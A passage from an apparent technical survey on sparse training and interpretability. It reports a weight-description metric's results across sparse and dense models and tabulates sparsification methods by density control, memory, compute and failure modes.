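Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measure interpretability without choosing a task or extracting a circuit. A language model writes a description of each weight, including a short program meant to pick out the text where the weight matters. To check the description, they remove the weight and then restore it only on the text the program picks out. If the description is good, this recovers most of the lost accuracy, while restoring the weight everywhere else instead has little effect.

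The percentages given at the start came from checking each description on one new sample of text. A stricter test uses ten samples and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, about 99% sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, about 98% sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

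The two models from the replication make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The stricter test widens the ratio between them from about 2 to more than 6. The absolute percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same with every description-writing model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

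This measure would suit comparisons of training recipes because it avoids the pruning step that caused trouble in the replication. However, the programs can test only simple patterns in nearby tokens, and the measure shows when a weight matters but not what that weight computes.

### The methods side by side

The table combines results from this and earlier sections. The memory figures are calculated for the example model with 411 million weights, 1 in 1,000 of them nonzero, and cover weights, gradients and optimizer state at 32 bits per number. The savings in compute assume hardware that can skip scattered zeros efficiently, which today's graphics processors mostly can't. The densities come from the experiments described, some of which used image models.

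| Method | Control over final density | Memory | Compute | Characteristic failure | Densities tested | Evidence on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ projection, masked weights reset to zero | Exact, unless a minimum per neuron overrides it | 6.6 GB | Same as dense; at best a third of that | Dead neurons; damage from steep late cuts | About 0.1% and up | Fewer edges in Gao and colleagues' models; mostly fewer nodes in the replication |
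| Top-$k$ mask over a hidden dense copy | Exact | 6.6 GB | Same as dense; at best a third of that | The mask keeps changing | 20% to 75% | None reported |
| Gradual pruning with permanent removal | Exact | 6.6 GB at first, less later | Could fall with density | Wrong removals are permanent | 1% and up | No fewer nodes in Zhang's vision models, pruned after training |
| Top-KAST | Exact | 1.6 GB for stored weights, plus a little for the trained ones | Could fall with the share of weights trained | Weights outside the trained set rarely return | 5% to 20% | None reported |
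| Prune-and-regrow (SET, RigL, SMET) | Exact | About 0.01 GB; RigL briefly needs 0.07 GB more | Could fall with density, except for RigL's dense gradients | Loss spikes after regrowth; most positions never tried | 1.4% and up; 6.25% and up in language-model pretraining | None reported |
| L0 gates with a fixed penalty | Indirect, by trial and error | 13.2 GB | Dense, plus sampling; 1.24 times as long as magnitude pruning in Gale and colleagues' transformer | All the gates close, or none do | 2% to 50% in a translation transformer | None reported |
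| L0 gates with a density constraint | Usually within about one percentage point | 13.2 GB | Dense, plus sampling | Density overshoots its target | 30% to 90% | None reported |
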